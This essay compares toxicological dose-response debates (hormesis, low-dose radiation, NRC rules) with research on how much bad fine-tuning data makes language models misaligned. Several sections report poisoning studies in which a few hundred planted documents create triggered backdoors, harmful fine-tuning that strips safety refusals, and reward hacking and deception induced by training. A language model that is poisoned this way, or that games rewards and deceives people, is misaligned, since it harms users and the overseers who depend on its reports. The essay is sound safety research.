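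Endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, are the best-known case in which low doses may be worse than higher ones. In *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues (2012) collected hundreds of examples of non-monotonic curves from studies of cells, animals and people. Hormones work at tiny concentrations by binding to receptors, so a chemical that mimics oestrogen can switch on growth at a low dose. At a higher dose, cells may respond by making fewer receptors, or the chemical may poison them, and growth falls again. If the growth causes the damage, the low dose is worse than both no dose and the high dose.

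Standard safety tests could miss such an effect. A company that tests 50, 500 and 5,000 mg and finds no harm at 50 mg will assume that 1 mg is even safer. But an effect that appears only at a low dose could also be a fluke. In 2018, the US National Toxicology Program published a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. One group of rats on the lowest dose had significantly more mammary cancers than its controls, but the groups on higher doses did not. Toxicologists who expect harm to rise with the dose can attribute this result to chance, while those who expect non-monotonic curves can count it as confirmation, and a single study can't settle which interpretation is correct.

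A language model could produce a similar curve. Heavy training on insecure code might make a model answer everyday questions with code or nonsense, which a judge would not count as misaligned. The misalignment rate could then peak at a moderate dose and fall at a high one, even though the high dose had not made the model any safer.

### Low doses of radiation

Nuclear workers provide some of the best evidence on low doses in people, because their employers monitor each person's exposure for years. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on INWORKS, a study of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. By the end of follow-up, 28,089 had died of solid cancers (those other than leukaemia and similar diseases). The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose, with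 a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. A gray is a large dose, and most workers had received only a small fraction of one.

When the team looked only at doses below 100 milligrays (mGy, thousandths of a gray), the estimated slope roughly doubled, although its confidence interval also widened. If low doses protected people, the slope should have flattened or turned negative in that range. Leaving out lung cancer changed the overall result only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain it. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) reports a shallower slope among 167,003 British workers, a rise of 28% per sievert (for this kind of radiation, about the same as a gray). The two results are not independent, because INWORKS includes workers from the British registry.

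These studies are evidence against a large benefit at tens of milligrays, but they can't exclude a small one at a few milligrays. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If risk rises with dose at the rate INWORKS estimated, an extra 10 mGy would raise that to roughly 20.1%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 2.3 million people in each group, more than seven times the total number in INWORKS. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* (2022) treats the cancer risk as well established above 100 mGy and the shape of the dose-response curve below that as an open question.

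Evidence for a benefit often comes from comparing places, and *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes how such comparisons can mislead. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town with high levels of radioactive radon gas, had much lower lung cancer mortality than the national average, and researchers suggested that the radon protected them. Six years later, another team grouped residents by the radon level in their homes and found no difference in cancer mortality. The national average was a poor control because people in Misasa differ from other Japanese people in more than radon exposure.

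### What US regulators have done since May 2025

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the linear no-threshold model in its 1991 radiation rules as a matter of policy, when there was no convincing evidence for a threshold. The rules limit a worker's dose to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. Even below that limit, operators must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

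In 2015, three petitions asked the NRC to stop relying on the linear model, and hormesis was a key argument for the change. Their proposals included doubling the workers' limit, giving the public the same limit as workers, and ending the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC denied the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was valid for radiation protection, and said that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported using it for that purpose.

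President Trump reopened the matter in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which called the linear model flawed and directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The Department of Energy, which sets rules for its own sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA too but keep the linear model. It had found no suitable alternative and no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer, and it cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The proposal also quotes an earlier paper in which NRC staff wrote that cells' defences against cancer are efficient but can fail, and that there is no reason to think they treat tumours caused by radiation differently from spontaneous ones. This resembles the additivity-to-background argument, in which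 the agent adds to a process that already gets past the body's defences in some people.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the exposure standards were not changing (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). The proposal would, however, let workers exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and let operators apply for higher public limits case by case. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the agency was weakening protection even while it confirmed the science behind the linear model. The NRC can consistently accept the model and loosen the rules, because it argues that the risk at very low doses is so small, and possibly zero, that reducing it further often costs more than it is worth. A developer could likewise believe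 that every bad training example does some harm and still decline to pay for finding the last of them.

The executive order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue final rules. On 22 October the agency finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026), but that rule concerned test data from demonstration reactors. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that speakers at a meeting expected the final rules in November. The July proposal departs from ALARA on grounds of cost and clarity, not hormesis.

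### Hormesis, adaptive response and vaccination

People who say that a little harm makes an organism stronger may have any of three effects in mind.

| Effect | First exposure | Later exposure | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormesis | Low dose of a poison | None | Better outcome than with no dose |
| Adaptive response | Low dose of a poison | High dose of the same or a similar poison | Less damage than after the high dose alone |
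| Vaccination | Weakened germ, or a part of one | The germ itself | Less disease than in unvaccinated people |

Calabrese's definition of hormesis is broad enough to cover adaptive responses, so it blurs the difference between testing a low dose alone and testing whether it protects against a later, larger dose. In the classic example, Olivieri, Bodycote and Wolff (1984) grew human white blood cells with a weakly radioactive ingredient and then gave them a much larger dose of X-rays. The cells had less chromosome damage than expected from the two exposures combined. This doesn't show that the weak radiation would have helped the cells without the X-rays.

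Vaccination works differently from both. The immune system learns to recognise one germ and remembers it, sometimes for decades, so a measles vaccine protects against measles but not against radiation or arsenic. Vaccination doesn't immediately improve general health, and some people get a fever. Vaccines are also safe mainly because the agent has been changed, and many contain no live germ at all. Before vaccines, doctors deliberately infected people with material from smallpox sores, a practice called variolation. It protected the survivors but killed roughly 1–2% of patients, compared with about 30% of those who caught smallpox naturally.

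Leaving 200 unmarked bad answers in a training set is more like variolation than vaccination, because the harmful material is unaltered. Raza and colleagues came closer to vaccination by using false claims that were labelled and paired with corrections. But their experiment included no later harmful training, so it could not show the kind of resistance a vaccine gives.

### What a claim of hormesis has to show

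The objections to Calabrese's evidence suggest five tests for any claim that a low dose is better than none.

1. **A true zero-dose control.** The unexposed group has to match the exposed groups in everything but the dose. The Misasa comparison failed on this point, and small details can matter even in a laboratory. *Collaborative study of thresholds for mutagens* (2018) had to check whether cells near the edge of a test plate behaved differently from those in the middle, because a badly placed control group could create a dip by itself.

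2. **Several low doses.** An experimenter who tested the hormetic rat curve only at 0, 10 and 50 mg would have missed its dip. Several neighbouring doses that all show a benefit are also harder to attribute to chance than one, provided that the control group is large enough, since they all share it.

3. **Replication.** Kitchin and Drane's complaint about unrepeated experiments applies with equal force to fine-tuning, where the random seed alone can change the result. A second sample of answers from the same model does not count as a replication, because it leaves the training run unchanged.

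4. **A prespecified endpoint.** Suppose a team tests five low doses on eight questions and compares each result with the control. That makes 40 comparisons. If the doses have no effect and the comparisons are independent, the team still has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" benefit at the usual 5% level. Naming the main outcome in advance removes the temptation to report only that one.

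5. **A check for harm elsewhere.** The team has to measure other outcomes on which the dose could plausibly do damage, including any that affect a vulnerable minority. For a model, these include answers to prompts that resemble the harmful data, and its behaviour after further training.

Calabrese and Baldwin also required an outcome that could move in either direction, but misalignment rates on the standard questions have little room to fall. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.2% of the time after training on secure code. Showing that a protective dose lowered this rate to 0.1% would take about 23,500 answers from each model. Harder questions, or a challenge test in which the zero-dose model often goes wrong, would make protection easier to detect.

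## What counts as a dose of harmful training data

Researchers who fine-tune language models have no agreed unit for a dose of harmful data. Toxicologists can debate the shape of a dose-response curve because they agree on how to measure dose, usually in milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight. Fine-tuning researchers report doses as percentages, numbers of examples or numbers of training steps, and "5% bad data" can refer to very different training runs.

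### One percentage, several doses

Suppose one developer fine-tunes a model on 6,000 examples, of which 300 are bad, and another uses 600,000 examples. The second developer can match the first one's share of bad examples (5%) or their number (300), but not both. The table assumes that each model goes through its data once, in shuffled batches of 16. A training step is one update to the model's weights, made after each batch.

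| | Small set | Large set, same share | Large set, same count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 300 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Harmless examples | 5,700 | 570,000 | 599,700 |
| Share that is bad | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Training steps | 375 | 37,500 | 37,500 |
| Steps with at least one bad example | about 210 | about 21,000 | about 300 |

If the share of bad examples determines the damage, the first two models should end up equally misaligned, but if the number of bad examples determines it, the first should match the third. The damage could also depend on how many weight updates include a bad example. The third model's bad examples almost never land in the same batch, so by that measure it gets a larger dose than the first, even though only one in 2,000 of its examples is bad.

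An experimenter who varies the number of bad examples can't hold everything else constant. If the total stays at 6,000, going from 5% to 50% bad adds 2,700 bad examples and removes 2,700 harmless ones, and either change could raise the misalignment rate. If the experimenter instead keeps the 5,700 harmless examples from the 5% mix and adds bad ones until they make up half the data, training takes 713 steps instead of 375, and the longer training could also affect the rate.

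Researchers can hold the number of training steps fixed by repeating examples. The 300 bad examples alone would fill 375 steps if the model saw each one 20 times. But a model may not learn the same thing from seeing one example 20 times as it would from seeing 20 different examples once.

The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A developer who may delete 200 bad answers from a set of 10,000 needs to compare training on all 10,000 with training on the remaining 9,800. A zero-dose control replaces the 200 with good answers, which isolates the effect of the bad answers' content. If the good answers are useful training data, this comparison overstates the benefit of deletion.

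### Count against share

Ten harmful examples can be enough to make a chat model much more likely to give harmful answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions and counted how often the answers received the worst possible harmfulness score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after ten examples and 91.8% after 100. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples, which took five training steps, and to about 80% after 50 examples.

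In share terms, all of those doses were 100%. Qi and colleagues also diluted the 100 harmful examples with examples of refusals, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. The number of harmful examples never changed, so the count alone can't explain the result. Nor was a dose of zero harmless. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, raised its rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. (These rates measure compliance with harmful requests, which is a different endpoint from misaligned answers to innocent questions.)

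Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, make the strongest case for measuring dose by the number of harmful documents. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data, here to create a backdoor that changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

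The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the success rate.

These results are consistent with those of Qi and colleagues, given what the harmless data contained. Refusals directly contradict compliance. In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues included one refusal for every planted example, so their ratio stayed constant and only the amount of unrelated data grew. Their conclusion therefore applies most directly to narrow, triggered behaviour that the rest of the data doesn't contradict. It may not apply to a developer's 200 stray bad answers, which have no trigger and are mixed with thousands of good answers to similar questions.

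They also found that an attack needed more planted examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on such examples, which would make the last row of the table above the relevant one.

In a follow-up, *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data can even strengthen the effect of a fixed dose. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training doesn't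 explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when none came from the German-speaking model, 58.7% when 30% did, and 0% when all did. The proposed explanation is that when all the lists come from that model, the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training ties German to the task and German doesn't appear in conversation. In the mixed set, the ordinary lists show the same task without German, so only the name predicts German.

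Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, the fraction of the trait that appears when the prompt contains the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned examples in everything except the trigger and the trait. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. If *q* = 1 and the constants take the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues chose (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), *L* is 3% for 300 bad examples on their own. It is 16%, 95% and 17% for the three sets in the table, so the number of bad examples matters far more than their share as long as some matching clean data are present. But the formula leaves out batch size. In the experiments,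 adding more clean data lowered the rate again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example.

The effect also appeared with harmful data. The team paired each example of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated grading criterion, with a system prompt that asked for that behavior. Every training set had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps. Under that system prompt, the misalignment rate was 4.3% before training, 6.7% after training on reward hacking alone, and 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were reward hacking. The rate under an ordinary prompt hardly changed. When the clean data were mathematics problems instead of tasks similar to the reward-hacking ones, the misalignment rate with the 20% mixture was only 6.0%.

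The share of bad data is a more natural unit for measuring general damage to a model's abilities. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining tokens while keeping the total fixed, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. A smooth theory predicts damage proportional to *ε*², because a small share of bad data moves the weights by an amount proportional to *ε*, and the loss near the clean model's minimum rises with the square of that movement. Cutting the share from 5% to 0.5% would then cut the damage a hundredfold.

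The measured damage instead followed *Cε*^*a*, where *a* was not a whole number. Both *C* and *a* changed during training and differed between model sizes, so the same share did different amounts of damage at different points in one run. The flat valley floor also matters for the additivity-to-background argument, which requires a curve that already slopes upwards at zero dose. If training has fully minimised prediction error on clean text, that measure doesn't meet the condition. A misalignment rate may still meet it, since pretraining doesn't minimise misalignment.

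### Steps and learning rate

The same examples can have a small or large effect depending on how long training lasts. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to present itself as unconditionally obedient. The number of conversations and their share of the training data stayed the same, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst-scoring answers to 7.3% of harmful instructions after three passes through them, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

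Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during a run of about 40 steps on insecure code, with 128 examples per step. After eight steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on roughly 1,000 insecure examples and had acquired at least 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code. It was not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code for the same number of steps, but its alignment then dropped sharply. In the other runs that became misaligned, the last safe copy came between steps 12 and 36, so the eight-step limit does not apply to every run. As with any no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the test, which used 720 answers per model, could also have missed a small rise in misalignment.

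In those runs, the number of steps and the number of bad examples rose together. Researchers can separate the amount of training from the number of bad examples by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, they removed 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

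### Potency

Some bad examples can also do much more harm than others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, insecure code had to make up three times as large a share of the training data as bad medical advice before misalignment appeared. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the subject of the bad advice (financial, medical or sports) affected misalignment far more than mixing in unrelated chat data did.

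In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured potency within a single dataset. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using batches of 16. They trained 12 models for each condition, one for every combination of four random initialisations and three shuffles of the data. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 45% after training on the full dataset.

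To rank the examples, the team used influence functions, which estimate how a measured behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The estimated influence of example *m* is

−∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*ₘ,

where ∇*φ* is the direction in weight space that makes misaligned answers more likely, ∇*ℓ*ₘ is the gradient of the loss on example *m*, and *H* describes the curvature of the total loss. An example scores high if training on it pushes the weights in the direction that favours misaligned answers. Because these are approximations, the team checked them by retraining models on filtered data.

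Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The gap was wider when the team trained on small selections. One selection of 295 examples, or 5% of the data, gave a rate of about 60%, while another of the same size gave about 20%. The first selection raised the rate above the original model's by three to four times as much as the second did.

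The highest-scoring examples tended to be confidently and plainly wrong. One told a mobile developer hoping to move into research to wait for an invitation to lead scientists at NASA. A low-scoring one recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Confidence and obvious error explained only part of the ranking, and a standard harmfulness classifier was less effective at picking out the consequential examples. Potency also depends on the model, so a developer can't safely reuse scores from a different one. On career advice, the rankings from different models sometimes correlated negatively, whereas rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

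Paulo and colleagues also varied the amount of data. A random 5% of the examples produced at least as much misalignment as the full set, while 1% (59 examples) produced little. The apparent threshold between 59 and 295 examples may partly reflect too few training steps, since 59 examples fill only four steps and the learning rate took ten to reach its full value. When the team repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the full set's misalignment, while the least influential 1% still produced very little.

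Above a 5% dose, adding more bad advice sometimes lowered the misalignment rate. This is not hormesis, because low doses did no better than zero. The original model's misalignment rate was below 5%, and even the mildest selection of bad advice at a 5% dose raised it to about 20%. Part of the modest decline at high doses is expected where the team added examples from most to least potent, since the later, weaker examples dilute the strongest.

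"5% of the data" in this experiment is also different from "5% bad data" in a mixture, because the 295 examples were the whole training set and all of them were bad. The small set in the table above has almost the same number of bad examples, plus 5,700 harmless ones. Paulo and colleagues' result shows that about 300 bad examples can be enough to misalign a model, but not that they would still do so in that mixture.

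### Format and length

Rewriting an example can change how much misalignment it causes, even if its content stays the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a test that converted advice and opinions into code, and insecure code into advice. For example, a chat answer professing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returned the same sentence. The misalignment rate fell in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. Two datasets with the same number of bad examples and the same harmful content can therefore differ about twofold in their effect.

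How harmful a dataset appears also depends on the test questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text. Bad advice may therefore look especially potent partly because so many of the usual test questions ask for advice.

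The length of the examples also affects the dose, but is easier to overlook. If bad answers average 50 tokens and harmless ones 200, a set with 5% bad examples has only 1.3% bad tokens. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the earlier exposure had made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

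### The minimum description of a dose

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. They warn that results are hard to compare across studies because data, models and training settings differ. A description of the dose would need at least seven items to allow such comparisons. The table's right-hand column fills these in for the developer with 200 bad customer-support answers, with invented values where the example has not yet given any.

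| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Number of distinct bad examples | 200 |
| Share | Percentage of examples, and of answer tokens | 2% of examples, 1% of tokens |
| Steps | Passes, batch size, total updates, updates that include bad examples, learning rate | One pass in batches of 16; 625 updates, about 170 with a bad example; learning rate 0.0001 |
| Potency | Misalignment rate of the same model after training on the bad examples alone, for a stated number of steps | 30% after 625 steps |
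| Timing | Training stage, and position within it | Supervised fine-tuning, shuffled throughout |
| Format | Kind of task, layout and length, for bad and harmless examples alike | Support chats; bad answers average 40 tokens, good ones 80 |
| Label | Whether anything marks the examples as bad or asks for the bad behaviour | None |

Timing is listed because the same examples may have different effects in pretraining and in fine-tuning. Labelling is listed because the developer's bad answers are unmarked, while Raza and colleagues' "vaccine doses" are labelled. This difference would be lost if doses were described only by their share of the training data.

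## Whether a small share of bad data is harmless on standard tests

A developer who finds 200 bad answers among 10,000 might argue that leaving them in will do no harm. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples in many proportions, models gave no misaligned answers when the share of bad examples was below a certain level, and the developer would point out that 2 per cent is far below it.

This conclusion also requires that the tests were sensitive enough to detect a low rate of misalignment and covered the kinds of misbehaviour that matter to the developer. The share of bad data that was safe in the experiments must be safe with the developer's own data and models too.

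### The case for a high threshold

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, in which they replaced a growing share of secure code with insecure code, or of correct health advice with subtly wrong advice. They asked each model 44 questions. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples or 25% of the health examples were bad. At 5%, the misalignment rate was zero in both cases. Wang and colleagues cautioned that their result was "not a lower bound", because data-poisoning attacks succeed with much smaller shares.

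In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per run, in four domains (code, finance, health and law). Bad answers made up 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the data. Outside code, they used obviously wrong answers in some runs and subtly wrong ones in others, and they repeated every mixture with three seeds. A judge model scored answers to general questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5.

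| Share of bad data | Code | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 |

The published health table repeats the finance figures exactly, apparently by mistake. In the health plot, misalignment is noticeable only beyond about 75% bad data.

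Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect of 10–25% bad data in three incompatible ways, although these figures look like strong support for a threshold. In their abstract, they write that it dramatically degrades performance in the domain but leaves moral alignment intact. In the results section, they call its effects on both performance and alignment insignificant. In the discussion, they write that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose by an order of magnitude. Their tables are consistent with the results section. With 25% obviously bad data, the judge rated none of 100 finance answers and one of 100 legal answers as poor or dangerous. For code the figure was 5%, compared with 4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

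The number of finance answers that the judge rated excellent did fall steeply, from 89 for the original GPT-4o to 16 after fine-tuning with 10% obviously bad data. But with 50% bad data, the count was 17. Since five times as much bad data didn't lower the count further, something else about the fine-tuning probably caused the drop, such as the style of the correct answers. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a model fine-tuned only on correct data. The point that Ouyang and colleagues plot as "100% correct" is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

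A control would have been useful, because even good answers can cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some models on the highest-rated answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site and others on the lowest-rated ones. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-rated answers caused more.

The best evidence for a sharply bent curve comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with harmless chat answers. On the eight standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. If the rate rose in a straight line from zero to the 20% that Betley and colleagues found with insecure code alone, it would be 18% at 90% insecure code. For this model, dataset and set of questions, the linear no-threshold model is clearly wrong at high doses, but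 the result doesn't show that the rate at low doses is exactly zero.

### Effects at smaller shares

Other mixtures show no sign of such a high threshold. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chat examples. The model's answers to 56 questions were misaligned 28.5% of the time. Epifano then deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with correct answers to the same medical questions, and trained for the same number of steps each time. The rates are averages over three seeds.

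| Bad answers left | Share bad, others deleted | Misalignment rate | Share bad, others corrected | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,849 | 50% | 28.5% | 50% | 28.5% |
| 6,164 | 47% | 28.4% | 45% | 24.8% |
| 5,137 | 43% | 26.8% | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| 3,424 | 33% | 26.3% | 25% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad answers barely reduced the misalignment rate. This is partly because the model went through the shortened dataset more than once, so it trained on bad answers only a third less often. But if the rate had fallen by the same proportion, it would still have dropped to 19%. If training on the chat examples alone would leave the model well aligned, most of the rise in misalignment must happen between 0% and 33% bad answers, so the rate climbs faster at low shares than at high ones.

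When the bad medical answers were mixed with corrected ones, the misalignment rate fell almost exactly in proportion to the share of bad data, whereas it changed little with the share when the same bad answers were mixed with ordinary chat. Correct medical advice directly contradicts the bad advice, while ordinary chat is mostly about other things. If the proportional trend continued below 25%, a 2% share of bad data would give a misalignment rate of about 1.1%, but Epifano did not test shares that low.

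Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, report harm from about 1% bad data. They mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main test was MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. In one case, a model playing a company's representative tells customers that a product is healthy, although it has information that the product contains harmful substances.

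Hu and colleagues write that 1% bad data cut Qwen's honesty score by 25% compared with the original model, and by more than 30% compared with a model trained on the ordinary examples alone. The table they cite has no row for 1% and covers a different benchmark, so the only support for the claim is a plot. For Llama, they give full MASK scores, and a higher score means a more honest model.

| Fine-tuning data | Stating facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
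|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary examples only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% bad | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% bad | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% bad | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% bad | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% bad | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% bad | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

After fine-tuning on data with 1% bad advice, Llama scored slightly higher on factual honesty than before fine-tuning, but 12 points lower than after training on the ordinary examples alone. The second comparison is better because fine-tuning itself can have a large effect. On statistics, training on the ordinary examples alone cut the score from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% bad advice did not change it further. An even better control would have included 100 correct medical answers, since the ordinary examples may have contained little medical advice.

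The reported scores for facts and disinformation fall most steeply when the first bad data is added. But Hu and colleagues give only one score per mixture, with no spread across seeds. The disinformation score jumps to 39.2 at 10% bad data, far above the scores on either side, which suggests that single scores can vary a lot by chance.

Hu and colleagues' second benchmark, DeceptionBench, is even noisier than their first. They cite it as evidence that 2% bad data is enough to make Qwen more deceptive, because its deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%. With about 180 test items, that is a rise from 34 deceptive answers to 41, well within the range of chance. Llama's rate was lower with 5% bad data than with ordinary examples alone (21.1% against 25.7%), which could equally be cited as evidence for hormesis. When the team switched to another set of ordinary examples, Qwen's rate showed no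 clear trend between 0% and 50% bad data. The MASK scores are a better reason to worry about a 1% share, but they need replication.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what studies measure. A model could pass Wang and colleagues' strict test and still mislead customers when a system prompt pressured it to. Honesty may be more sensitive to bad data than general alignment is. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, misalignment rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception but by 13 on their general alignment benchmark.

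Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference when they tested their code mixtures with 179 prompts on a wider range of misbehaviour. As the share of insecure code grew, the models' tendency to write vulnerable code rose above the baseline first, and broader kinds of misbehaviour followed at higher shares. The threshold on the 44 general questions would therefore be the wrong one for a developer of a coding assistant to use.

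A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the eight standard questions often differed greatly across these behaviours. Even models trained only on harmful data can have a rate near zero on the standard questions. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to answer inside special tags. When the standard questions were asked without that instruction, only 0.0–1.0% of the answers were misaligned.

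The effect of bad data also depends on its domain. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on 90% bad code gave poor or dangerous answers to 49% of coding questions but no evil answers to general ones. At the same share, models trained on bad financial or legal advice gave evil answers 22–47% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that their code data caused less misalignment partly because of how they generated it and partly because models trained on it often answer with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. The effect also varies within a domain, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad career advice.

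Models also differ in how susceptible they are to bad data, but not in a consistent order. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the highest misalignment rate on the standard questions was about 2% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, yet Epifano's 14-billion-weight model became badly misaligned when half its data was bad medical advice. A developer therefore can't rely on a safe share found in an experiment with another model, or even with the same model and a different kind of bad data.

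### What a rate of zero can show

Even for a fixed model and a fixed set of questions, a test that finds no misaligned answers does not rule out a low rate of them. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers from every model to each of the eight standard questions. If none of a model's 800 answers is misaligned, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on its rate of misaligned answers. If that rate carried over to ordinary use, an assistant handling a million conversations a year could give about 4,000 misaligned answers.

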